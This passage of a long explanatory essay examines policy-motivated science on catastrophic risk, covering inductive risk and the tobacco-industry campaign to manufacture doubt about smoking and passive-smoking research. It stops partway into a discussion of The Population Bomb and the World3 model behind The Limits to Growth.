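# Historical cases of policy-motivated science on catastrophic risk

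## What makes science on catastrophic risk policy-motivated?

Policy-motivated science is research in which someone chose the question, the assumptions, the timing or the publicity partly to influence a policy decision. The term describes how the work came about, and the result may be true or false. Research on catastrophic risks, which could harm whole populations, is policy-motivated more often than most research. People who find a large danger usually want somebody to act on it, and the people who would pay for the remedy have reason to hope the finding is wrong. Since the 1950s, scientists, governments and companies have fought over smoking, population growth and resource limits, the ozone layer, nuclear war and the climate. Some of the warnings proved far more accurate than others, and a few led to lasting law. The same questions about motive and accuracy now arise over evidence that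 artificial intelligence is dangerous.

The older term "normative science" overlaps with "policy-motivated science" but is harsher. In *Normative Science*, Lackey (2004), a fisheries biologist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, used it to criticize science with a built-in policy preference, usually an unstated one. Lackey's example was the phrase "ecosystem health", which sounds like a measurement but depends on a view about which landscapes are good. Calling science "policy-motivated" is not an accusation, and the term also covers researchers who openly state the policy they want, such as a ban.

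### Where a policy aim enters research

In an invented case, an ecologist suspects that a new seed coating is killing wild bees across a large fruit-growing region. She fears for the harvests that depend on the bees and wants the government to ban the coating before spring sowing.

Her aim can first affect her **choice of question**. She could measure what the coating does to bees, what a ban would do to farmers, or whether the older insecticides farmers would return to are worse for bees. She picks the coating's effect on bees because the case for a ban rests on it. Her answer may be sound, but the minister won't learn from it whether the older insecticides are worse.

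The scientist also chooses her **assumptions and thresholds of proof**. Nobody knows how much of the coating a wild bee swallows, so she takes a figure from the upper end of the plausible range. She counts bees that don't return to the nest as dead, and she accepts somewhat weaker statistical evidence of an effect than her field normally would. She could defend each of these choices in a seminar, but they all make the coating look more harmful.

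The researcher can also use **timing and publicity** to influence policy. Parliament votes in February and the journal's reviewers will not finish until June, so she posts a draft in January. She gives a newspaper her worst-case figure, while the full range appears on page 14 of the draft.

**Funding** works mostly through the other three. A conservation charity paid for her study and would probably not have paid for one on farm incomes. The manufacturer pays another laboratory for a ten-day trial of a harm that takes a whole season to appear, which can produce a reassuring result without any falsification. A close real-world parallel is the testing of the painkiller OxyContin. *Pills and the damage done* (2024), a paper on the opioid epidemic, cites a review of the trials that Purdue Pharma sponsored and submitted for the drug's approval in Canada. The longest lasted 24 days, and none made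 a meaningful attempt to assess addiction or misuse.

### What a motive proves

The ecologist may be right, because whether the coating kills bees doesn't depend on what she hopes or who paid her. Concluding that a claim is false because a scientist wants it to be true is as bad an argument as concluding that it is true for the same reason. Critics often argue this way against scientists. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* (2026) lists attacks on scientists' personal motives among the standard tactics for making a settled matter look open.

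A motive is still a reason to check a study's findings, and the best evidence for this comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Cochrane (an international network that pools medical evidence), compared studies of drugs and devices by who had paid for them. Industry-sponsored studies reported results favourable to the sponsor's product 1.27 times as often as other studies did (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). Differences in scores on the usual checklists for bias did not explain the gap, and the sponsored studies scored better on blinding, which means hiding which patients receive which treatment.

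It is much less clear whether political conviction biases results in the same way. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed an experiment in which 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The researchers had stated their own views on immigration policy beforehand. Teams that favoured immigration tended to estimate more positive effects than teams that opposed it, and five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. But the raw difference in averages was small, and it became large only after an adjustment for the teams' academic disciplines. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reported that the difference lost statistical significance once they restored 80 data points which,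 they said, a coding error had dropped. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that there was no such error. An effect this sensitive to modelling choices is weak evidence for general claims about biased researchers. Regardless of that dispute, the teams' estimates from identical data ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, which leaves plenty of room for researchers' motives to affect their results.

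Genuine results can also mislead policy makers if someone selects which ones they see. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model in which scientists compare an old option, which works half the time, with a new one that is slightly better. A propagandist forwards to policy makers only the results that happen, by chance, to favour the old option. Under many settings the scientists converged on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite, even though every result they had seen was real. The simulated policy makers never discount what the propagandist sends and may count the same result twice, so we can't infer much about the size of the effect on real ministers. Policy makers who listened to more of the scientists were harder to fool, which is probably true outside the model as well.

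### Inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence alone cannot settle how much evidence the ecologist needs before she says that the coating kills bees. Scientists can never completely verify a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and that threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had put the question in that form at all.

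Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Some simple arithmetic shows why it matters so much for catastrophes. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *M* the cost of missing a real danger, and *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm, that is, a warning about a danger that later evidence shows to have been absent or far smaller than stated. Suppose that action, if taken, works. Then waiting costs *pM* on average and acting costs (1 − *p*)*F*, so acting is the better bet whenever

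*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is one half. If missing the danger is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to one in a hundred, so it can be reasonable to act on thin evidence of a catastrophe. But the formula is easy to abuse, since anyone free to make *M* as large as they like can justify acting on almost no evidence. Critics who charge someone with alarmism mean that the person has stated a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence allows. Much of the dispute over such charges is about whether the person has let a low threshold for *action* inflate their estimate of *p*.

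Rudner's argument concerned the moment when a scientist accepts a hypothesis. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showed that similar judgements come up much earlier. Her main example was a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who had fed rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Regulators relied on the study for years. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven experts could not agree and decided by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then permit too much dioxin, while calling every doubtful growth malignant may impose needless costs on industry. Blinding could not fully remove the problem, because the higher doses had left liver damage that any pathologist would recognise on the slide.

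Interpreting the results raised the same difficulty. The rats on the lowest dose showed no significant rise in cancer. Small doses might therefore be safe, but with only 50 animals at each dose, the study could not have detected a one-percentage-point rise, which would matter a great deal across a population of millions. Countries that assumed a safe threshold set permitted levels about a hundred times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States. Larger studies reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

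Douglas argues that values may help scientists decide how much evidence is enough but may never serve as evidence. By that standard, our ecologist may accept a weaker statistical pattern because she thinks losing the bees would be worse than an unnecessary ban, but it would be wrong for her to count a missing bee as dead because that helps her case.

### The case for keeping values out

Richard Jeffrey thought that scientists should decline this job. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) imagined a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a test on a sample. A physician wants it for children and a veterinarian wants it for pet monkeys. They have the same evidence, but the physician needs far more certainty, so a scientist who "accepts" that the batch is safe cannot serve them both well. The scientist should instead give each of them the probability that the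 batch is safe and let them decide. On this view, the ecologist tells the minister how likely the coating is to kill bees, and the minister, who answers to voters, weighs the two mistakes.

This division of labour is attractive, but Jeffrey acknowledged its problems. It requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers a probability on a hypothesis, and it would be hard to carry out even with one. It also doesn't look much like science as practised, since textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached. Rudner had already raised a deeper objection, that a scientist who announces a probability of *p* thereby accepts the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection among the weightiest and allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to his theory.

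Douglas's dioxin slides seem to me the harder problem for Jeffrey. Before anyone calculates a probability, somebody has to classify the doubtful growths, and the minister never sees them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for science advisers, who must for practical reasons make value judgements of their own. Jeffrey's advice to report the probability and leave the ban to the minister remains good for the last step. For the earlier steps, the best available remedy is disclosure, which Rudner also asked for when he called for precision about which value judgements an inquiry contains. The ecologist can state how she classified the doubtful cases and show what the answer would be if she had classified them the other way.

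### Who produces it

Scientists who campaign are the most visible producers of policy-motivated science. The historian of physics Spencer Weart distinguishes outsiders, who warn the public about a danger and trust that policy will follow, from insiders, who advise officials in private. The physicists who built the atomic bomb did both after 1945, and helped to win civilian control of nuclear energy in the United States in 1946. Combining the roles is risky, as when President Nixon disbanded his science advisory committee after some members publicly opposed his plans for missile defence. Scientists have also campaigned on opposite sides of the same question. In the debate over nuclear weapons tests, Linus Pauling held that low-level fallout must cause millions of cancers and birth defects, while Edward Teller held that the harm was negligible. According to Weart, both camps agreed that the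 real issue was how to prevent nuclear war, and the effects of low doses remain unsettled.

An official scientific assessment is an organised review in which appointed experts judge the published evidence for decision-makers. The best-known producer of these assessments is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body. An assessment's question and timetable are openly chosen to meet a policy need, but the rules of procedure are supposed to keep that need from influencing the findings.

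Industries that fund research to delay action need much less from science than campaigners do. A campaigner has to persuade people that something is true, while a company that wants delay only has to persuade them that nobody knows yet. Manufactured doubt means funding or promoting research and criticism to make a well-supported finding look unsettled. Weatherall and colleagues distinguish two methods: promoting independent studies that happen to suit the company, and paying for new studies but publishing only the helpful ones.

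### What makes a finding count, and a policy last

Being right does not get a finding used. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied how scientific information reached decision-makers in water management, farming, fisheries and El Niño forecasting, and concluded that it needs three qualities in the eyes of its audience:

- **Credibility** is how far an audience believes that a finding is technically sound. Most people cannot check this for themselves, so they go by who did the work and how.
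- **Salience** is how far a finding bears on a choice the audience actually faces, at a time when it can still use the answer.
- **Legitimacy** is how far an audience believes that a finding was the product of a fair process that heard all affected sides.

A finding that seriously lacks any one of the three can fail even if it has plenty of the other two. An international biodiversity assessment went largely unread by the governments it was meant for because it pursued questions that interested them little. The three also conflict with each other. If our ecologist plans her study with ministry officials, she will probably measure something they can use, but the manufacturer will say that politicians designed it. Keeping the officials out protects her credibility, but she may then answer a question nobody in government has. Cash and colleagues studied natural resource management, not catastrophes,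 so their scheme is better used as a set of questions to ask about each case than as a law.

*Durable policy* here means a binding measure that stays in force for at least a decade and through changes of government. This excludes voluntary pledges and laws that the next administration repeals. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere easily qualifies. The ten-year threshold is a convention. A durable policy need not be a good one. Weart notes that governments came to limit radioactive emissions far more strictly than comparably harmful pollution from other industries, such as coal-fired power stations, and leaves open whether that was a success.

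The table gives the main dates for each case. The tobacco dates come from Weatherall and colleagues, and the 1983 climate date comes from Weart.

| Case | Main dates |
|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1952: *Reader's Digest* article on smoking and cancer. 1953: experiment linking cigarette tar to tumours in mice. 1954: cigarette makers' research committee begins work. |
| Population and resources | 1968: *The Population Bomb*. 1972: *The Limits to Growth*. |
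| Ozone | 1974: first warning that CFCs, chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. 1987: Montreal Protocol, the treaty to limit them. |
| Nuclear winter | 1983: study of severe cooling caused by smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war. |
| Climate | 1983: US Environmental Protection Agency report on fossil-fuel emissions. 1988: founding of the IPCC. 1998: first "hockey stick" graph of past temperatures. 2009: "Climategate", the release of climate scientists' stolen emails. |

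## How was tobacco research used both to warn and to delay?

Officials in England and Wales recorded 612 deaths from lung cancer in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis probably explained part of the rise. Researchers mainly suspected that the rest was due to tobacco or to air pollution from sources such as car exhausts and tarred roads. Britain's Medical Research Council called a conference on the problem, and the physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill planned a study in 1947. They were looking for a cause, and their paper recommended no policy, so the founding work on smoking was barely motivated by policy. Companies that wanted to prevent regulation later brought policy aims into the research, followed by officials who wanted more regulation.

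### The evidence on smokers

Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, used a case-control design, which compares the pasts of people who have a disease with the pasts of similar people who do not. Twenty London hospitals notified them of cancer patients. Interviewers questioned each lung cancer patient about smoking, and then questioned a patient without cancer, of the same sex and about the same age, usually in the same hospital. The results for men were:

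| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer patients | 647 | 2 |
| Patients without cancer | 622 | 27 |

The odds that a lung cancer patient had smoked were 647 to 2, and for the other patients they were 622 to 27. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio:

(647 / 2) ÷ (622 / 27) ≈ 323.5 ÷ 23.0 ≈ 14.

Lung cancer is uncommon enough that the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so smokers were very roughly 14 times as likely as non-smokers to get it. That estimate depends heavily on the two lung cancer patients who did not smoke, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 59. The amounts smoked were firmer evidence. Among the men who smoked, 26% of those with lung cancer smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of those without it.

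The interviewers usually knew which patients were thought to have lung cancer, and might have pressed them harder about cigarettes. Doll and Hill could check this because 209 of the patients whom the interviewers took for lung cancer cases did not have it. Those patients' recorded smoking habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer and differed sharply from those of the real cases. Patients who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who didn't, which did not fit the idea that smoking causes lung cancer. Doll and Hill reported this result without explaining it away, and Ronald Fisher, the most eminent statistician of the time and a consultant to the British tobacco manufacturers, later emphasized it.

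In *When truth is unwelcome*, Thun (2005) quotes Doll, who was surprised that most cancer researchers and physicians were so reluctant to accept the conclusion. A case-control study relies on patients' memories, so the next step was a cohort study, which records people's habits first and then tracks who dies. Doll and Hill did this with more than 34,000 male British doctors and published early results in 1954. In the United States, E. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society recruited about 188,000 men, according to an interview published by the Cancer History Project. After about 20 months, they found considerably higher death rates among regular cigarette smokers.

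By 1964 there were 25 case-control studies, with a combined odds ratio of 5.43, and seven cohort studies, in which smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a history of how American officials reasoned about causes, gives both figures. The cohort studies, which had the better design, showed the larger effect, though one would expect the opposite if faulty memories had produced the association. One likely reason is that the hospital patients used for comparison in the case-control studies included people with other diseases that smoking causes.

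Fisher's alternative explanation was a gene that made people both fond of smoking and prone to lung cancer. The American statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 with some arithmetic. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *k*. Let *s* be the share of smokers who carry the gene and *n* the share of non-smokers who do. The smokers' risk relative to the non-smokers' is then

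(1 + *s*(*k* − 1)) / (1 + *n*(*k* − 1)).

If the gene is more common among smokers, this fraction is always smaller than *s*/*n*, however dangerous the gene is. To explain a ratio of 10.8, the gene would have to be more than 10.8 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found such a gene, and a gene could not easily explain a fifteenfold rise in deaths within 25 years.

In 1965 Bradford Hill listed nine considerations for deciding whether an association is causal. Four are how strong the association is, whether different researchers find it in different populations, whether the exposure comes before the disease and whether more exposure brings more disease. The other five are whether the exposure is linked to one disease in particular, whether a mechanism is plausible, whether a causal link fits what else is known, whether experiments support it and whether similar causes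 have similar effects. Hill did not intend the list as a scoring system and said that none of the nine was indispensable. Smoking, for example, is not linked to one disease in particular, because it causes many.

### The industry's response

The cigarette companies acted before the cohort results were available. In December 1953, shortly after newspapers reported that cigarette tar had caused tumours in mice, the heads of leading American manufacturers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and brought in the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. Its founder, John W. Hill, convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*.

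On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and that authorities disagreed about the cause. They also promised to put their customers' health above every other consideration and to pay for research. Much of this was defensible at the time, since many scientists still disagreed. But the companies were asking for proof, which by Rudner's reasoning is too high a threshold when a mistake would kill smokers. They kept saying much the same thing for decades as the evidence of harm grew.

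The promised research body was the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Its scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a respected geneticist who had once led the main American cancer charity. The committee gave grants to real scientists at good universities, but much of the money went to general questions about the biology of cancer and comparatively little to whether cigarettes caused it. Without requiring fraud, this funding produced a steady supply of other possible causes and a continuing reason to wait. Alan Blum, a physician who studies the history of tobacco, told the Cancer History Project that the industry met each new study with a call for more research. He also said that the American Medical Association stayed almost silent on smoking from 1964 to 1979 while taking $18 million in research money from the industry.

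The clearest evidence of intent is a 1969 memo from the cigarette manufacturer Brown & Williamson, written five years after the US government concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. It states that "Doubt is our product" because doubt was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind.

### A committee the industry had approved

In May 1962 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he agreed that smoking caused cancer. Kennedy replied that the matter was sensitive and the stock market was in enough difficulty already. Two weeks later the Surgeon General, Luther Terry, announced a committee of experts. *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024) describes how officials chose the committee's members. LeMaistre and Farber sat on the committee and Shopland worked for it, so their account is friendly, though well documented.

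Terry invited health charities, the American Medical Association and federal agencies to help, along with the industry's lobbying arm and Clarence Cook Little. Some people objected that involving the industry would bias the study in its favour. On 24 July the group agreed to exclude anyone who had taken a strong public position on smoking. Three days later it had a list of 155 names, and Terry told the participants that they could strike out any name for any reason. They struck out five. According to Peter Hamill, the official in charge of recruitment, the tobacco representatives struck out nobody. Hamill then picked the committee members from the remaining 150 and made sure to include two whom the industry had first proposed. Time's *Smoking*, a report on the committee's findings, said that three of the ten members smoked cigarettes.

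This way of choosing members gave the committee a great deal of legitimacy but less expertise, because the rule against public positions excluded nearly everyone who had studied the subject. The ten members were new to it and had some 7,000 papers to review. Shopland recalled that they spent their first two meetings working out what to do. One member's draft of the cancer chapter emphasized inherited susceptibility so heavily that another member, the epidemiologist Leonard Schuman, took 30 days off work to rewrite it. When officials tried to shorten the timetable in May 1963, the members threatened to resign together.

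Terry had also split the work into two phases. The committee would first judge the hazard, and what to do about it would be decided in a second phase, possibly by other people. This is close to the division of labour Jeffrey had recommended, although the committee did more than report probabilities. On Saturday 11 January 1964, with the stock market closed, it announced that cigarette smoking caused lung cancer in men. Average smokers had nine to ten times the risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers at least twenty times. The committee called for "appropriate remedial action" without specifying any.

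The committee also made at least one large mistake. It classed smoking as a habit and not an addiction, partly because Maurice Seevers, its specialist in habit-forming drugs, applied the World Health Organization's definitions of the time. The error favoured the industry, which is some evidence that the members were not determined to find against it. The companies kept disputing the science, but they had praised the selection of members as fair and could hardly call the committee stacked.

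### Other people's smoke

The dispute over passive smoking mattered to the industry because harm to bystanders is a reason to ban smoking in offices, restaurants and aeroplanes. Governments might stop at a warning label if the only risk is to smokers, who can be said to accept it. In a history of late responses to hazards, the European Environment Agency describes the industry's work on second-hand smoke from the 1970s as a repeat of what it had done in the 1950s.

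*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. After adjustment for review quality, topic, date and peer-review status, the odds of a review reaching that conclusion were 88 times as high if its authors had industry ties (95% confidence interval 16 to 477). Industry ties were the only factor that predicted the conclusion.

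A news item in the medical journal BMJ, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, reported that reviews linked to the tobacco industry were "88 times more likely" to find no harm. That confuses odds with probability. Of the linked reviews, 94% found no harm, compared with 13% of the others, so they were about seven times as likely to do so. The study does not show whether money changed anyone's mind, because companies may have hired people who already doubted the harm. Either way, the effect on a policy maker reading the reviews is much the same. About three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them, so such a reader would not have known which ones to discount.

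### The case against the EPA

Critics also accused the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which warned about the risks of smoking, of shaping its science to suit policy. *Respiratory Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (1992), which the EPA released in January 1993, classed second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen and attributed to it about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers. The industry said that the EPA had chosen this conclusion first and adjusted the statistics to reach it.

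The main evidence used against the EPA was its choice of confidence interval. Across 11 American studies, women who had never smoked but whose husbands did had 1.19 times the usual risk of lung cancer. The EPA reported a 90% interval, from 1.04 to 1.35, where most researchers would have reported a 95% interval. A 90% interval is narrower, so it excludes 1 (no effect) more easily. In *Setting the Record Straight* (1994), the agency replied that it was using a one-tailed test, which looks only for harm, not protection. It thought this reasonable because direct smoking was already known to cause lung cancer, and it had used 90% intervals for other pollutants, such as radon and dioxin.

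Widening the EPA's interval to 95% gives roughly 1.02 to 1.39, which still barely excludes 1. The narrower interval therefore made a fragile result look somewhat firmer, but did not create it. Fontham (1994), whose own study was the largest of its kind, even quoted the EPA's narrower interval as a 95% interval.

A better objection is that a relative risk of 1.19 is small. Cornfield had shown that a hidden cause could explain the finding about smokers only if it were more than ten times as common among them as among nonsmokers. A hidden cause that was powerful enough could explain the finding about smokers' wives if it were only about a fifth more common among them. Poor diet was one candidate. The EPA answered with the pattern across all 30 studies, which came from eight countries. All 17 studies that measured how much the husbands smoked found a raised risk among the most exposed women.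 The trend also held in Japan, where people ate little fat. The agency put the odds against so many significant results arising by chance at more than ten million to one. That rules out chance, but the calculation cannot detect a bias that many studies share. The consistency across countries is more persuasive.

Tobacco companies and growers sued the EPA over its report in 1993. In July 1998 William Osteen, a federal judge in North Carolina, ruled that the agency had broken the law authorizing its research, which required an advisory group with an industry representative. He also found that the EPA had publicly committed to a conclusion before the research began and then departed from its usual methods to support it, and he struck out the report's chapters on lung cancer. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit overturned his ruling in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002)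 because the report imposed no legal duties on anyone, so the courts had no power to review it. The appeal judges did not say whether Osteen was right about the science or the procedure. Campaigners who say the courts cleared the EPA are therefore wrong, as are critics who cite the 1998 ruling as if it still stood.

Landman and Glantz (2009) describe a Philip Morris strategy of delay called "sand in the gears", which they say held up the EPA's assessment by two and a half years. Still, Terry had shown thirty years earlier that an assessment could involve the industry from the start and reach a conclusion the industry didn't want. The EPA did submit its drafts to a panel of independent scientists, who unanimously endorsed the conclusions. But it left out the industry representative required by law, which gave its opponents a complaint about procedure that didn't depend on the health evidence.

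Later evidence mostly supported the EPA. The Surgeon General's 2006 report estimated that living with a smoker raises the risk of lung cancer by 20 to 30%, close to the EPA's figure. It also found a similar increase in heart disease, which kills far more people and which the EPA had not assessed. *Effect of passive smoking on health*, a 2003 BMJ editorial, still called the impact disputed. The same issue carried a large study by James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat, partly funded by the tobacco industry, that found no significant link. In Quillette's *Dogmatism, Data, and Public Health* (2023), a researcher who had seen no clear association in his own early data complains that others treated poor studies as confirmation. His complaint is fair for the weaker studies. A large American cohort study of older women, reported in 2015, found no significant increase in lung cancer among non-smokers exposed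 to smoke overall, but a borderline one among women who had lived with smokers for 30 years or more. The effect on lung cancer is probably real but small enough that individual studies will keep missing it.

### What policy followed

Americans smoked about 15% fewer cigarettes in the three months after the 1964 report, but only 5% fewer over the whole year. In 1965 Congress passed a law that required warning labels but stopped states from demanding stronger ones. Cigarette advertisements had left American television and radio by January 1971. The companies' research bodies lasted until 1998, when a settlement with American states dissolved them. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public for decades. Her judgment also barred the companies from re-creating the research bodies, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate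 members of the scientific community?*, a study of the companies' recent presence at scientific meetings.

The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty came into force in 2005 and has more than 180 parties. The United States signed it but has never ratified it. One article requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests, which is nearly the opposite of Terry's approach in 1962. Terry had not seen the industry's internal documents, which the treaty's drafters had read.

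The newest measures ban tobacco sales to everyone born after a certain date, so the legal age rises every year. New Zealand passed the first national law of this kind in 2022, but a new government repealed it in early 2024, before the ban took effect. The Maldives began enforcing one in November 2025 for anyone born from 2007 on. British legislation, which the House of Commons passed in March 2025, covers anyone born from 2009 on. None of these measures is old enough to count as durable policy, unlike the labels and the advertising ban.

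About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and 11.5% in 2021. In a foreword to *Clearing the Air*, the health economist Kenneth Warner estimates that tobacco control has prevented at least 10 million early deaths in the United States since 1964, and that smoking killed 20 to 25 million Americans over the same period. Nobody can say how many of those deaths were due to manufactured doubt. Nicotine is addictive and cigarettes were cheap, and many people who believed the warnings kept smoking.

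### Did the same people move on to other issues?

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued that a few scientists who helped the tobacco industry also brought its methods to debates about acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate. Their central figure is Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. From the late 1970s, Seitz helped the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds distribute about $45 million for medical research. In 1984 he co-founded the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that first defended President Reagan's missile defence plan and later questioned the evidence on global warming. Fred Singer, another physicist, disputed the science on ozone and climate, and in 1994 co-wrote an attack on the EPA's passive-smoking report for a think tank that had tobacco funding.

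Oreskes and Conway think these scientists were driven more by politics than by money. The scientists had worked on weapons and rockets during the Cold War and, in Oreskes and Conway's view, saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. On this account, their policy aim was as strong as any campaigner's and led them to defend whichever industry was facing regulation.

Few critics dispute the documents behind the tobacco chapters, which are very hard to argue with. They object instead to the book's wider claims. Defenders of Seitz point out that Reynolds's money paid for good science, including some of Stanley Prusiner's research on prions, which later won a Nobel Prize. That is true, but it is compatible with the charge, since John W. Hill had advised the companies to fund respectable research. The Marshall Institute complained that the book attacked people's characters instead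 of their arguments. This is partly fair, because Seitz's work for Reynolds cannot show that he was wrong about the climate, though it is a reason to check what he wrote.

The tobacco industry may not have invented these methods either. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, a study of internal documents about tooth decay, notes that sugar companies set up a research foundation in 1943, and that the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* credits the sugar industry with inventing many of the techniques. Hockett's move is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and companies in trouble could well have come up with the same methods independently.

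The most detailed challenge to Oreskes and Conway's account concerns William Nierenberg, a physicist who co-founded the Marshall Institute with Seitz. They hold that he played down the danger of warming when he chaired the committee behind a 1983 National Academy of Sciences report on carbon dioxide. His son Nicolas and two co-authors went through the academy's archives and argued in 2010 that the report reflected what most of the committee believed at the time. If Nicolas and his co-authors are right, Oreskes and Conway misjudged one of the main figures in their book, though Nierenberg had no part in the tobacco story.

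## What did The Limits to Growth and The Population Bomb predict, and were they right?

Two bestsellers, *The Population Bomb* (1968) and *The Limits to Growth* (1972), warned of deaths still to come from hunger, pollution and the exhaustion of raw materials, whereas the research linking smoking to lung cancer had explained deaths that had already happened. Both books openly called for changes in policy. *The Population Bomb*, by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, called for an end to population growth, and *The Limits to Growth*, by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called for an end to industrial growth as well. Ehrlich gave dates for his famines, so his predictions are easy to check. The MIT team mostly avoided dates, and people still argue over whether events are following its computer model.

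### Ehrlich's famines

Ehrlich studied butterflies at Stanford. The head of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, urged him to write a book because of a lecture he had given on the human future. According to his obituary in Stanford Magazine, *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth* (2026), he wrote *The Population Bomb* in "three weeks of evenings" with his wife Anne, who received no credit, and it sold 3 million copies. In the prologue he declared that the battle to feed humanity was already lost. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could now prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

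Famines in the 1970s and 1980s killed several million people, a few per cent of the number Ehrlich forecast. War or government policy caused or worsened most of these famines, which struck Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and elsewhere. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) cites World Bank figures showing that the death rate did not rise in any year between 1964 and 2020. Between 1968 and 1990, the world's population grew from about 3.5 to 5.3 billion, while the food supply rose from roughly 2,300 to 2,600 calories per person per day.

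New varieties of wheat and rice, grown with more fertilizer and irrigation, explain much of the difference. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Birth rates also fell, partly through coercion in India and China. Ehrlich's warning doesn't explain why his forecast of famines in the 1970s was wrong, although some of his defenders say that a warning can prevent the disaster it describes. He had said that no crash programme could stop the famines, and plant breeders had begun their work in Mexico in the 1940s.

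A better defence of Ehrlich's forecast is to count deaths from ordinary hunger as well as famine. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) attributed perhaps 10 to 20 million deaths a year to malnutrition, directly or indirectly. At that rate, hundreds of millions of people would die within twenty years even without a famine. But hunger was already at that level when Ehrlich was writing, and he forecast something much worse. *The Population Bomb* also includes scenarios that he labelled as mere possibilities, but the forecast in the prologue is not one of them. In 2009 the Ehrlichs wrote that the book's most serious flaw may have been too much optimism.

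### How World3 works

*The Limits to Growth* began with the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials who wanted new policies for global problems. In 1970 Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer, offered the group a method he had developed for simulating factories and cities. His former student Dennis Meadows then led a team that built a larger model, World3, with money from the Volkswagen Foundation.

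World3 tracks five main quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, capital (factories and machines), food, non-renewable resources and pollution. The computer works out each stock in the model, such as the number of people, from its previous value:

new level = old level + time step × (inflow − outflow).

For population, the flows are births and deaths. Their rates depend on other levels, which creates feedback loops. *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012) describes a line-by-line reconstruction of the program. Only 12 of the program's roughly 150 equations update levels. Most of the others link parts of the model to each other, and the program needs more than 400 estimated numbers.

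In the *Limits to Growth* model, two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more goods, including equipment for new factories. Other loops restrain growth. If population outgrows the food supply, deaths rise. As miners use up the best ores, each tonne of metal takes more capital to extract, which leaves less to invest elsewhere. Eventually investment no longer replaces the machines that wear out. Industry shrinks, and farms that depend on fertilizer and fuel produce less food.

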